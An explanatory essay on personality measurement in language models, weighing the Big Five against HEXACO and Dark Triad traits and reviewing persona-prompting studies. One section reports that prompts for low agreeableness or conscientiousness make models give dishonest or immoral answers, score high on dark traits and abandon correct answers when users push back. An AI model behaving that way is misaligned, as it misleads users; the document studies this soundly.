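# Is the Big Five enough to describe personality in language models, and what would dark traits, values and motives add?

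## What do psychologists mean by personality, and whose personality is it in a language model?

In psychology, personality means the enduring characteristics that shape how a person thinks, feels and behaves. Researchers have recently applied the idea to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024) reviewed early work on the subject and found that most attempts to assess a model's own personality give it a questionnaire written for people and score the answers. The usual questionnaire measures the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To judge whether five traits are enough for a language model, it helps to know how much of a person they were meant to describe, and who or what is answering when a model fills in the questionnaire.

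### Traits, motives, values and beliefs

We infer a person's extraversion from many observations, such as seeing them talk to strangers at a party or tick "agree strongly" next to "is talkative". Psychologists call a quantity of this kind a construct. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) defines a construct as a latent property that researchers cannot observe directly and so measure through indicators such as questionnaire answers. Intelligence and anxiety are also constructs.

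A trait is a lasting tendency to behave, think or feel in a certain way across many situations. Psychologists distinguish traits, such as irritability, from states, such as anger. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) reports that laypeople make much the same distinction, seeing traits as stable and caused from within, and states as brief and caused from outside.

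Two colleagues, Maya and Tom, both cover other people's shifts, stay polite in arguments, and get the same high score for agreeableness. Maya helps because she cares how her colleagues are doing, while Tom helps because he wants a say in who gets promoted and doing favours gets him one. They share a trait but differ in motive, which is what a person is trying to get or avoid. They probably also differ in values, the broad goals that people rank by importance, with Maya ranking the welfare of those around her above power and Tom doing the reverse. Tom's helpfulness also depends on a belief, something he takes to be true. He believes that people return favours, and if he stopped believing this, he would have little reason to keep helping.

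The difference between Maya and Tom shows when a colleague who is leaving next week needs a shift covered. Maya says yes, while Tom presumably finds an excuse because the colleague won't be there to return the favour. But a trait score averages over many situations, and the two behave alike in most of them.

A more detailed trait measure might capture some of this. Each broad trait summarises several narrower ones, which psychologists call facets. The 240-item questionnaire by Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, two of the main developers of the five-factor model, divides agreeableness into trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty and tender-mindedness. Tom could well score low on straightforwardness. The borders between traits are not entirely fixed, though. Costa and McCrae place warmth under extraversion, but all ten judges whom John asked to sort trait words put it under agreeableness,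 and ratings of real people supported that placement.

### How five factors came out of the dictionary

The Big Five started from the dictionary rather than from a theory of the mind. The lexical hypothesis is the idea that people coin words for the differences that matter in dealing with one another, so a language already contains most of the important personality characteristics. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched an unabridged English dictionary and listed almost 18,000 terms that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. They sorted them into traits, temporary states, judgements of conduct (such as "worthy" or "irritating"), and a remainder of physical features, talents and doubtful cases. Most later research kept only the traits. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell cut a list of 4,500 trait terms to 35 variables, largely because the calculations for a longer list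 would have cost too much.

Those calculations are factor analysis, which goes roughly like this:

1. Many people rate themselves, or people they know, on a long list of trait words.
2. The researcher computes how strongly each pair of words correlates across those people. Those who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves assertive, for instance.
3. An algorithm looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that would reproduce the whole table of correlations. Each word gets a loading on each factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how closely the two go together.
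4. The researcher decides how many factors to keep, rotates them so that each word loads mainly on one, and names each factor after reading the words that load on it.

If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation that the analysis implies between words *j* and *k* is the sum of the products of their loadings:

*r(j,k)* ≈ λ(*j*,1)·λ(*k*,1) + … + λ(*j*,5)·λ(*k*,5)

John and colleagues give loadings from a study in which psychologists described 280 people. On the extraversion factor, "talkative" has a loading of 0.85, "assertive" 0.83 and "quiet" −0.83. If we ignore the other four factors, the correlation between two words should be the product of their loadings, which is about 0.71 for "talkative" and "assertive" and about −0.71 for "talkative" and "quiet". One extraversion score per person can therefore summarize a whole block of the correlation table.

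In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed eight samples based on Cattell's variables and found "five relatively strong and recurrent factors". But Cattell's drastic pruning of the list might have produced those five. In 1990 Lewis Goldberg had people rate themselves on a much longer list of 1,710 adjectives and found the same five factors, which hardly changed when he allowed for more factors. Peer ratings gave nearly the same results.

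- **Openness**: the breadth, depth and originality of a person's mental life.
- **Conscientiousness**: impulse control in the service of tasks and goals, as in planning, keeping to rules and finishing what one starts.
- **Extraversion**: an energetic approach to the world, with sociability, assertiveness and positive emotion.
- **Agreeableness**: a cooperative and trusting attitude to other people, as against an antagonistic one.
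- **Neuroticism**: proneness to anxiety, sadness and tension, as against an even temper.

The factors summarise how people differ from one another and do not show that each person has five parts inside them. Goldberg chose the word "big" because each factor is so broad, and John and colleagues warn against reading the scheme as a claim that only five traits exist. The factors researchers find also depend on which words they include. A Dutch team left out words for intellect and talent but kept words like "sadistic" and "criminal", and its fifth factor was unconventionality and rebelliousness. German researchers included the intellect words and found intellect as the fifth factor. Two Italian teams started with the same vocabulary but found different factors. The first four factors recur more consistently across languages than the fifth, and the evidence outside the Germanic languages is more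 mixed.

Another line of research concerns the Dark Triad, three traits linked to exploiting or harming others. Machiavellianism is cynical, calculated manipulation of other people for one's own ends. Narcissism combines grandiosity, a sense of entitlement and a strong desire for admiration. Psychopathy, in the subclinical form found in the general population, combines callousness, impulsiveness and little remorse. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) describes the three as offensive but not pathological, so a high score is not a diagnosis. Tom's wish for influence does not make him Machiavellian unless it comes with deceit or contempt.

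### Why some psychologists wanted more than traits

McAdams (1995), in *What Do We Know When We Know a Person?*, argued that a list of traits is not enough to describe a person. His example is Lynn, a travel-loving freelance writer he met at a dinner party. By the end of the evening he could fairly easily rate her as high on extraversion and openness, somewhat high on neuroticism, and medium on agreeableness. He calls this level of description a "psychology of the stranger". Trait ratings compare someone with other people and hold more or less regardless of the situation, which makes them useful for sizing up a person one has just met. But because they are so general, they can't capture that Lynn is an atheist who admires missionaries because they believe in something, or that she listens well one to one but badly in a group.

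McAdams puts such facts on a second level, personal concerns, which includes motives, values, goals, coping strategies and anything else that belongs to a particular time, place or role. Motives contrast most sharply with traits because they point to a future state. Someone with a strong power motive wants to have an impact on other people, whereas an extravert is extraverted whether or not she is trying to be. The third level is the life story, the account a person keeps revising of how they became who they are and where they are heading. McAdams thinks this level may apply only to adults in modern societies that prize individuality, and he says he can know his eight-year-old daughter very well without it. So the number of levels worth describing varies even among people, and it is an open question how many a language model has.

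Costa and McCrae agreed that personality includes more than traits, but they thought goals, habits and attitudes result from traits interacting with an environment. On that view, measuring traits well would capture what underlies the rest. McAdams found this premature and cited a study in which personal goals did not fit the five-factor pattern. That study alone is weak evidence, and he left the links between levels to future research. His argument does establish that traits and goals are different kinds of description. Whether measuring both improves prediction is a separate question of incremental validity, which is the gain in predicting an outcome when a new measure is added to existing ones.

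### What a language model is, for this purpose

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it a small piece at a time. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and conversations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting this text well requires modelling people. In a story where Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, the likely next sentence depends on David's ambitions and on what Linda does not know. After pretraining, the network can continue text in the voice of almost anyone.

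Post-training turns the network into an assistant. Developers adjust its parameters so that its replies to users become more helpful, more accurate and less harmful. Part of this is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Some post-training is character training, which RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* defines as post-training meant to build traits, values and manner into the parameters. A system prompt is text that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. It gives the model instructions, which may include a role to play, but doesn't change the parameters.

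Marks and colleagues therefore distinguish the Assistant, a character, from the network that writes its lines, as we distinguish a character in a novel from the novelist. They are unsure how complete this picture is. Post-training might also give the network goals of its own, and Anthropic's *persona selection model* adds that longer and more intensive post-training could make future models less persona-like. But we need some such distinction to say whose personality a questionnaire has measured.

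### Default character, assigned persona and knowledge of people

The default character is how a model behaves when nobody has given it a character to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, while system prompts told it to be one of 275 characters, from an editor to a ghost. They then asked the same questions with no system prompt, or with a plain one such as "Respond as yourself". When they compared the models' internal activity, they found one main dimension along which the characters varied, and the default lay almost at one end of it. On the next nine dimensions, the default lay much nearer the middle. The default is therefore recognisable among the characters a model can play, but the models tended to drift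 away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own workings.

An assigned persona is a character described in a prompt for the model to play. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which the system prompt specifies a person with a randomly chosen level (high, medium or low) of each Big Five trait, and the main prompt contains the questionnaire. The researchers used random personas to get varied answers. A profile from such a run mostly reflects the instructions.

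A model can also have learned how people's traits go together, whatever its own character is like. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave several models the 20 Big Five answers of each of 816 people and had them predict the same people's answers on nine other scales, including ones for stress, resilience and emotion regulation. The correlations between scales in the predicted data followed the human ones closely (R² of 0.92 for Gemini 2.5) but were exaggerated, with a slope of 1.42 where 1 would mean no exaggeration.

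Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, found similar knowledge inside a language model. They compared how 385 traits relate to one another in the internal activity of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct with how they relate in millions of human ratings of fictional characters, and the two patterns correlated at 0.77. The human ratings were of characters such as Severus Snape, and none were of Qwen itself.

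The same questionnaire item can test a model's default character, an assigned persona, or the model's knowledge of personality. One such item is "I see myself as someone who is helpful and unselfish with others", answered from 1 to 5. With no role assigned, it tests the default character, and a chatbot will plausibly answer 5. If the system prompt says "You are a loan shark who enjoys the work", the item tests the persona, and a model playing the role well should answer 1. These answers do not contradict each other, because they describe different characters. To test knowledge, a researcher can ask how a person who strongly agreed with the item would rate "starts quarrels with others", or have the model name the Big Five trait the item belongs to, as Harada and Hamada did. The correct label does not describe a character.

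In practice, the three are easy to mix up. A model needs knowledge of loan sharks to play one convincingly. Liu and colleagues' prompt told the models to role-play each participant, but the result concerns the models' knowledge, because the study compared their answers with those of real people. Wen and colleagues note that many chatbots decline questions about their personal opinions, and that some researchers get round this by adding a role description or rewording the items in the third person. Either workaround may produce a usable score while changing what it measures. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) takes a cautious approach, using "personality" only for patterns in questionnaire answers, without claiming that the model has traits in the human sense.

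### What makes a measurement good

Psychologists judge a questionnaire by its reliability and validity. Novikov and colleagues collected the human figures given here. Reliability is how consistent scores are when someone repeats the measurement. People who retake a Big Five test after some weeks get scores that correlate at about 0.67 to 0.85 with their earlier ones. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the construct it is named after. Convergent validity is how well different measures of the same construct agree, and different Big Five questionnaires usually correlate at 0.6 to 0.9 on the same trait. Discriminant validity requires that measures of different constructs not correlate too highly. Correlations between Big Five traits commonly exceed 0.2 and occasionally reach 0.3.

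Reliable scores are easy to produce and don't by themselves show that a test has measured personality. A respondent, human or machine, who picks 4 ("agree a little") for all 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, reprinted by John and colleagues, gets the same scores every time. After the usual reversal of items that describe the opposite of a trait, those scores are 3.6 out of 5 for openness and between 3.1 and 3.3 for the other traits. This looks like a mildly open-minded character, but openness is higher only because two of its ten items are reversed, a smaller share than in the other scales.

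The test of validity for a model depends on which of the three quantities a researcher wants to measure. Scores for a default character should match how the model behaves in ordinary use, and scores for an assigned persona should match the persona. Scores for knowledge of people should match data from people. The models of Liu and colleagues do well on this last test, but they could do just as well if their default characters had no stable traits.

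## Why is the Big Five the usual choice for language models?

Researchers usually choose the Big Five partly because psychologists found its traits in the words people use to describe one another, and a language model learns from an enormous amount of text containing such descriptions. If the lexical hypothesis is right, a model that learns to predict these words should also learn the differences between people that they mark. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, rely on this argument for one of their two questionnaires and for the adjectives they use to set a model's traits.

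Researchers also choose the Big Five because the tests already exist. The IPIP-NEO, a free questionnaire with 60 statements for each trait, is available in many languages, and the 44-item Big Five Inventory takes a few minutes. Researchers can also compare a model's scores with decades of results from people. For example, extraverted people tend to report more positive emotion and agreeable people less aggression, so a model's answers should show the same links if the test works. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator is popular too, but Serapio-García and colleagues reject it because of doubts about its reliability and validity. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, prefer the Big Five for the same reasons. They also had 846,304 Facebook posts to train on, each labelled with its author's Big Five scores.

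Finally, the Big Five is a convenient way to change how a model writes and answers, and the evidence for it is strongest in this use.

### Finding the five factors in a model's word probabilities

If models pick up the Big Five from text, it should be possible to recover the five factors without a questionnaire. Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, tried this with models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral families. They showed a model a personal story, asked for one adjective to describe its author, and recorded the probability of each of 100 trait adjectives as the answer. Each story became a row in a table and each adjective a column. After taking logarithms and correcting for the fact that some adjectives are simply more common, they applied singular value decomposition, a relative of factor analysis that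 splits the table *X* into three parts:

*X* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

*V* shows how strongly each adjective belongs to each underlying dimension, and *U* shows where each author falls on it. Σ holds a number σ for each dimension, which reflects how much of the table that dimension accounts for. The first five dimensions captured 74.3% of the variance:

(σ₁² + … + σ₅²) / (sum of all σ²) = 0.743

The five matched, from largest to smallest, extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness. For instance, "energetic", "bashful" and "reserved" all had large entries on the first.

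This resembles Goldberg's result with human raters, but the materials made it likely. GPT-4 had written the stories as characters with assigned Big Five traits, and Goldberg had chosen the 100 adjectives as markers of the five factors. The characters therefore differed by design in five ways that the adjectives were good at detecting. A harder test would use stories by real people and adjectives that nobody had selected to mark those factors.

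The personality in this experiment is also the storyteller's, not Llama's. Suh and colleagues used the five dimensions to guess whether each author was high or low on each trait, and in three of the four pairs they compared, the base model guessed better than the chat version. A base model has only been pretrained, so it can recognise an introvert before its developers have given it an assistant character. In *Assessing personality using zero shot generative AI scoring*, seven commercial models scored real people's Big Five traits from written streams of thought and video diaries, and agreed with the people's own questionnaire answers about as well as established methods do. Like the predictions of Liu and colleagues, both results concern models' knowledge of people, not their default character.

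### Testing the questionnaires on 18 models

Serapio-García and colleagues asked whether Big Five questionnaires meet the usual psychometric standards when a model fills them in. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Their first problem was that reliability and validity depend on correlations across many respondents, and each model is only one respondent.

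They solved this by varying the prompt, combining 50 short biographies, 5 ways of introducing a statement and 5 ways of presenting the answer scale to make 1,250 simulated respondents. One biography describes a person who loves mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. They instructed the model to answer in a way that matched the biography. Each simulated respondent rated 419 items, from the two Big Five questionnaires and 11 scales for related things such as aggression and creativity. They gave the model one item at a time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

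One of their measures of reliability was Cronbach's alpha, which shows whether the items for a trait rise and fall together:

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) · (1 − Σσᵢ² / σₓ²)

Here *k* is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of item *i* across respondents, and σₓ² is the variance of the total score. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and α is 0. If the items are strongly positively correlated, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum, and α approaches 1. PaLM 62B, a base model, had values between −0.55 and 0.67. A negative value means that answers that should have agreed tended to vary in opposite directions. Flan-PaLM 62B, the same model after fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses (instruction tuning), had values that averaged in the mid to high 0.90s.

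The validity results followed the same pattern. To test convergent validity, Serapio-García and colleagues correlated each trait's score on one questionnaire with its score on the other. The average correlation was 0.90 for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, at the top of the usual human range. It was 0.82 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B and 0.00 for the base version. For discriminant validity, they required these same-trait correlations to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Only five of the 18 models met this threshold: the three largest Flan-PaLM variants, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o. All six base models failed both checks. Larger instruction-tuned models also better reproduced the links psychologists find in people between these traits and outside scales, such as the link between agreeableness and low aggression.

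Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning matters so much because whatever helps models follow instructions and understand language also helps them emulate personality. That seems plausible. A love of mushroom ravioli in a biography reveals almost nothing about a person's conscientiousness, so the model has to invent the rest of the person and stay consistent over hundreds of separate questions. Good models do this well, but they are playing an assigned persona. A model could have a high alpha on this task and still show no particular character without the biography.

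The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, limits the finding to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". In an announcement by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García likewise spoke of models that "mimic personality". Researchers separately dispute whether the answers really fall into five factors and how much of the pattern is response bias.

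### Setting a trait and finding it again in the text

The same team then tried to set the traits deliberately. They added adjectives for the narrower facets to Goldberg's list, for a total of 104, and used qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to create nine levels of each trait. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the level in the prompt and the questionnaire score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. The size of the change varied more. Going from the lowest level to the highest moved Flan-PaLM 540B's score by 3.67 points out of a possible 4, but Mistral 7B Instruct's by only 0.78.

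Setting all five traits at once was harder. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o could still shift each trait by at least 2.5 points on average, but Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness score rose only from 2.88 at the extremely low setting to 3.52 at the extremely high one.

It shows little if a model agrees that it is talkative after being prompted with "extremely talkative", so Serapio-García and colleagues also had four of the models write social media posts under the same 2,250 trait prompts. They scored the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, a research tool that estimates personality from text. The prompted trait levels correlated with the levels estimated from the posts at 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model. The lowest correlation for a single trait was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B.

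Questionnaire scores also predicted the personality expressed in the posts, with an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. But the comparison is uneven, because the same prompt produced both the questionnaire answers and the posts, which favors a higher correlation for the models. The prompts also ran all the way to "extremely" at both ends, whereas most people are somewhere in the middle, and a wider spread of traits makes a correlation larger. Still, the posts show that the prompts affect more than questionnaire answers.

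Other teams have trained models to show traits instead of prompting them with adjectives. Li and colleagues used the Facebook posts to build 100,000 short dialogues in which one speaker shows a high or low level of a trait, and trained models on them. On questionnaires, the trained models showed more pronounced traits than prompted ones, and the correlations between their traits were closer to those in humans. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) lets the user choose a value from 0 to 100 for each trait. On three models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, the chosen values correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with scores on questionnaires left out of the training. The typical error was 8.9 to 12.4 points, compared with 18.0 to 25.4 for a prompt that only stated the numbers. The training did include other Big Five questionnaires, which must have helped. Human raters found the trained models' conversations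 a little less natural than prompted ones.

### Do Big Five prompts affect safety?

People worry that an AI system will lie or help someone do harm, and it is not obvious that five broad traits cover that. The best reply to this objection comes from Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*. They put the trait adjectives into the system prompts of five models and then ran standard benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common false beliefs, ETHICS tests moral judgement, and MMLU tests general knowledge. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers with no persona, then with extremely low conscientiousness, then with extremely low agreeableness.

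| Model | TruthfulQA | ETHICS (commonsense) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2 / 44.4 / 80.5 | 71.4 / 38.7 / 41.3 | 84.6 / 67.8 / 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.1 / 72.9 / 75.0 | 71.5 / 67.0 / 39.5 | 89.4 / 88.3 / 87.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.2 / 65.0 / 74.5 | 64.9 / 60.1 / 44.7 | 89.0 / 86.3 / 87.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.5 / 43.3 / 57.2 | 67.0 / 45.2 / 38.4 | 77.8 / 69.8 / 73.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.6 / 50.6 / 47.7 | 63.0 / 51.3 / 43.0 | 63.5 / 58.9 / 52.6 |

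Low agreeableness had a more consistent effect than low conscientiousness. It cut the commonsense ethics score by 20 to 32 points in every model, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick lost less than two points on general knowledge. Low conscientiousness severely harmed GPT-4.1's performance, and the model abandoned its answer in 98.8% of cases when a user challenged it, up from 9.5%. DeepSeek-V3 lost only about five points on TruthfulQA and on commonsense ethics, but it abandoned its answer in 80.7% of cases when challenged, up from 40.5%. Prompting for low agreeableness also raised GPT-4.1's Dark Triad scores. On a dark-trait questionnaire, its psychopathy score rose from 1.33 to 4.56 out of 5, and its scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism both reached 5.

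It is unclear how much of this is due to the traits, because the low-agreeableness prompt contains the words "extremely immoral" and "extremely dishonest", and the low-conscientiousness prompt contains "extremely careless". A model that gives immoral answers after being told it is immoral is following instructions. The ethics scores fit this reading. The commonsense questions have two possible answers, and all five models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they could presumably still identify the right answer and gave the other one. It is also debatable whether "dishonest" belongs under agreeableness, since the HEXACO model gives honesty its own factor.

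The results for extraversion are harder to explain away. That prompt uses words like "friendly", "talkative" and "cheerful" and doesn't mention truth or morals, yet TruthfulQA scores fell by 3.1 to 9.4 points in all five models. A high-openness prompt changed them by at most 2.4 points. So a trait can have side effects beyond what its adjectives describe, as one would hope of a useful construct. But the effects are small, and they don't always rise or fall with the level of the trait. In every model, a prompt for medium agreeableness gave better TruthfulQA scores than high agreeableness, low agreeableness or no persona at all. Perhaps the noncommittal wording of that prompt encourages caution.

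The main result is less sensitive to rewording. When Fitz and colleagues changed the conscientiousness prompts, including their tone and the order of the adjectives, TruthfulQA still averaged 79.9% for high conscientiousness and 66.5% for low. Their safety results need more careful interpretation. They count a lower score on WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, as a drop in a safety-relevant metric, but a model that knows less about such attacks is hardly more dangerous. All of these benchmarks record answers to questions, so they don't show what a disagreeable model would do with access to someone's email.

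### The missing comparison

Together, these experiments make a good case for using the Big Five to describe and set assigned personas. A developer who wants a more reserved tutor, or a safety tester who wants a hostile persona, can get a fair approximation by adjusting the five traits.

These studies do not show that another scheme would do worse. The main objection to the Big Five is that it leaves things out. Testing this would mean giving the same models the same number of adjectives from a rival scheme and comparing the results, which none of these teams did. Serapio-García and colleagues leave HEXACO to future work, and Fitz and colleagues list their reliance on a human scheme as a limitation. Human psychology has a similar problem. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* argues that agreement on a few broad traits reinforces itself, because studies of what personality predicts almost never compare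 one trait model with another.

This evidence also mostly leaves out a model's default character, the one it shows without an assigned persona. With no persona, GPT-4.1 scored 4.13 for agreeableness and 2.47 for neuroticism in the study by Fitz and colleagues. This fits the profile that *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports for recent models, with high openness and agreeableness and low neuroticism. DeepSeek-V3 scored close to the midpoint on all five traits. But when Serapio-García and colleagues checked questionnaire scores against written text, every text came from a model with an assigned persona. None of these studies tested whether GPT-4.1 is more agreeable than DeepSeek-V3 in ordinary conversation. This gap matters because people increasingly use such scores to compare AI systems and to support claims about how to govern them, as *Personality Without Persons* (Zierahn,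 Cachero and colleagues, 2026) points out.

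## What does the Big Five leave out in people?

Psychologists disagree about how much the Big Five's omissions matter in people, though none claims that five scores capture a whole person. One way to find out is to choose an outcome worth predicting, such as cheating at work, and calculate a new measure's incremental validity, which is how much it improves prediction over the Big Five alone. This gain has a simple formula when there is one old measure and one new one.

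### How much does a new measure add?

Suppose an employer predicts how much employees cheat on their expenses (y) from their agreeableness (a), and a consultant proposes testing for a dark trait (d) as well. *R*² is the share of the variance in cheating that the predictors account for. With agreeableness alone, it is the square of the correlation *r*(y,a). Adding the dark trait raises it by:

gain in *R*² = (*r*(y,d) − *r*(y,a)·*r*(a,d))² / (1 − *r*(a,d)²)

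The product *r*(y,a)·*r*(a,d) is the correlation we would expect between the dark trait and cheating if agreeableness were the only link between them. Subtracting it leaves the part that agreeableness can't explain. The denominator is the share of the dark trait's variance that doesn't overlap with agreeableness.

In an example with invented numbers, cheating correlates at −0.40 with agreeableness and 0.50 with the dark trait, and the two traits correlate at −0.60 with each other. Agreeableness alone explains 0.40² = 0.16 of the variance in cheating. If the dark trait were related to cheating only through its overlap with agreeableness, their correlation would be (−0.40)·(−0.60) = 0.24. The actual correlation is 0.26 higher, so adding the dark trait explains a further 0.26²/(1 − 0.60²), or about 0.106, of the variance. Together the two traits explain about 27%.

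If the employer had started with the dark trait, that trait alone would have explained 25%, and agreeableness would have added less than 2%. So someone could use the same data to promote the dark-trait test or to argue for dropping the agreeableness test.

A new scale can also improve prediction without measuring anything new, if the existing scale measures its trait poorly. For example, if the agreeableness questionnaire is short and noisy, a second noisy questionnaire about agreeableness will improve the prediction because the two together measure the trait more accurately than the first alone.

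### Block's critique and the search beyond five

Jack Block made the best-known general criticism of the Big Five in *A Contrarian View of the Five-Factor Approach to Personality Description* (1995). He argued that researchers relied too heavily on factor analysis, which can only rearrange what they put into it, and that many of the studies behind the five factors started from lists of variables that earlier researchers had already shaped. He also doubted that everyday trait words were a good enough basis for a science, because laypeople coined them for their own purposes and a psychologist may need distinctions that no single adjective expresses. He objected, too, that the factors don't explain how one person's impulses, fears and self-control work together.

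Goldberg's study of 1,710 adjectives is a fair answer to the worry about preselected lists, at least for English. It doesn't address the other complaints, because it still relies on everyday words. Goldberg and Gerard Saucier titled their reply to Block "So what do you propose we use instead?" That is a reasonable question, but a lack of alternatives doesn't make the five factors complete.

A few years later, in *What Is Beyond the Big Five?* (1998), Saucier and Goldberg looked for gaps themselves. They assembled 53 clusters of adjectives that might lie outside the five factors, including some for attitudes, attractiveness, height and girth. They then used data from a sample of adults to find clusters that were reliable but that the Big Five predicted poorly. Religiousness stood out, along with some clusters that hardly count as personality, such as height. Humour, frugality and cunning were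 borderline, with multiple correlations of roughly 0.30 to 0.45 with the Big Five. They concluded that the Big Five left out little of consequence in personality as psychologists usually define it.

Paunonen and Jackson (2000), in *What Is Beyond the Big Five? Plenty!*, looked at the same data and drew the opposite conclusion. They counted about ten traits as lying largely outside the Big Five, including honesty, deceptiveness, conceit, thrift, conservatism, humour and religiousness. The disagreement is mostly about how much of a trait the Big Five must explain before they can be said to cover it. A multiple correlation of 0.45 means that the Big Five account for 20% of the differences between people in a trait. That may be enough for someone who wants a broad description of personality, but someone who wants to predict how thrifty a person is will care about the other 80%. Some of that remainder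 is measurement error, but error is unlikely to account for all of it.

Honesty, deceptiveness and conceit are the interesting items on Paunonen and Jackson's list, because they seem to belong together. Other psychologists were already finding them grouped together in other languages.

### A sixth factor for honesty

HEXACO is a personality model named after its six factors: Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, Extraversion (the X), Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness. Lee and Ashton (2005), in *Psychopathy, Machiavellianism, and Narcissism in the Five-Factor Model and the HEXACO model*, trace it to eight studies of personality words in Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish, which produced similar sets of six factors. Ashton, Lee and Goldberg later found much the same six factors in English, using a word list as long as the one in which Goldberg had earlier found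 five.

Honesty-Humility has four facets:

- **Fairness**: avoiding fraud and corruption.
- **Sincerity**: being genuine with people.
- **Greed avoidance**: having little interest in wealth, luxury and status symbols.
- **Modesty**: being unassuming.

Extraversion, conscientiousness and openness are almost the same in HEXACO as in the Big Five, but HEXACO's Agreeableness and Emotionality are rotated versions of Big Five agreeableness and neuroticism. Low HEXACO Agreeableness largely means being ill-tempered, quarrelsome and vengeful, while sentimentality, including crying when others cry, belongs to Emotionality. Two researchers who report scores for "agreeableness" may therefore mean different things by it.

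The Replication Index blog post *A Big-5 Model of the Hexaco-100 Items* (2020) traces the main difference between the Big Five and HEXACO to how they treat traits like morality, kindness and modesty. The Big Five uses a single broad agreeableness factor to explain why these traits go together. HEXACO uses two factors, so it allows for patient, forgiving people who would cheat on their taxes and for scrupulously honest people with a terrible temper. *Empirical, Theoretical, and Practical Advantages of the HEXACO Model of Personality Structure* (Ashton and Lee, 2007) argues that HEXACO also predicts several findings that the Big Five leaves unexplained.

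Six-factor solutions replicate about as well as five-factor ones, so replicability is not a reason to prefer five. Saucier (2009), in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*, compared how well factors from different studies match, on an index where 1 means a perfect match. Six-factor solutions averaged about 0.75, which is only moderate agreement, and earlier comparisons of five-factor solutions had given about the same.

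### Are dark traits just low agreeableness?

The missing honesty factor matters most for the Dark Triad. Paulhus and Williams (2002), in *The Dark Triad of personality*, asked whether narcissism, Machiavellianism and subclinical psychopathy were the same trait. They gave 245 psychology students a questionnaire for each, plus the Big Five Inventory. The three dark traits correlated at between 0.25 and 0.50, which is too low for them to be the same trait, and each had its own profile. Only psychopathy was associated with low neuroticism. Narcissists were the most inclined to overrate themselves, and some claimed to know of people and events that the researchers had made up.

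Paulhus and Williams concluded that the three Dark Triad traits deserve separate measurement. But agreeableness was the only Big Five trait that correlated with all three, always negatively. They described this shared core of disagreeableness as "disturbingly normal – even banal". Both psychologists who think the Dark Triad adds something and those who think it is mostly low agreeableness can cite this paper.

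Lee and Ashton gave 164 students a HEXACO questionnaire and the same Big Five questionnaire that Paulhus and Williams had used. They also used the same scales for narcissism and Machiavellianism, but a different one for psychopathy.

| Correlation with | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five agreeableness (Paulhus and Williams) | −0.47 | −0.36 | −0.25 |
| Big Five agreeableness (Lee and Ashton) | −0.44 | −0.04 | −0.39 |
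| Honesty-Humility (Lee and Ashton) | −0.57 | −0.53 | −0.72 |

Honesty-Humility is the better match here. The link between narcissism and agreeableness almost disappeared in the second sample. Chance alone would not usually produce so large a change in groups of this size, so neither number deserves much confidence.

Lee and Ashton also tested whether the Big Five and HEXACO factors could each account for the correlations between the dark traits, much as extraversion accounts for the correlation between "talkative" and "assertive". Machiavellianism and psychopathy correlated at 0.66, while the Big Five implied a correlation of 0.21 and HEXACO 0.47. Narcissism and psychopathy correlated at 0.37, while the Big Five implied 0.03 and HEXACO 0.32. Paulhus and Klaiber (2020) also found a clearer pattern with HEXACO, and called the attempt to map dark traits onto the Big Five "messy".

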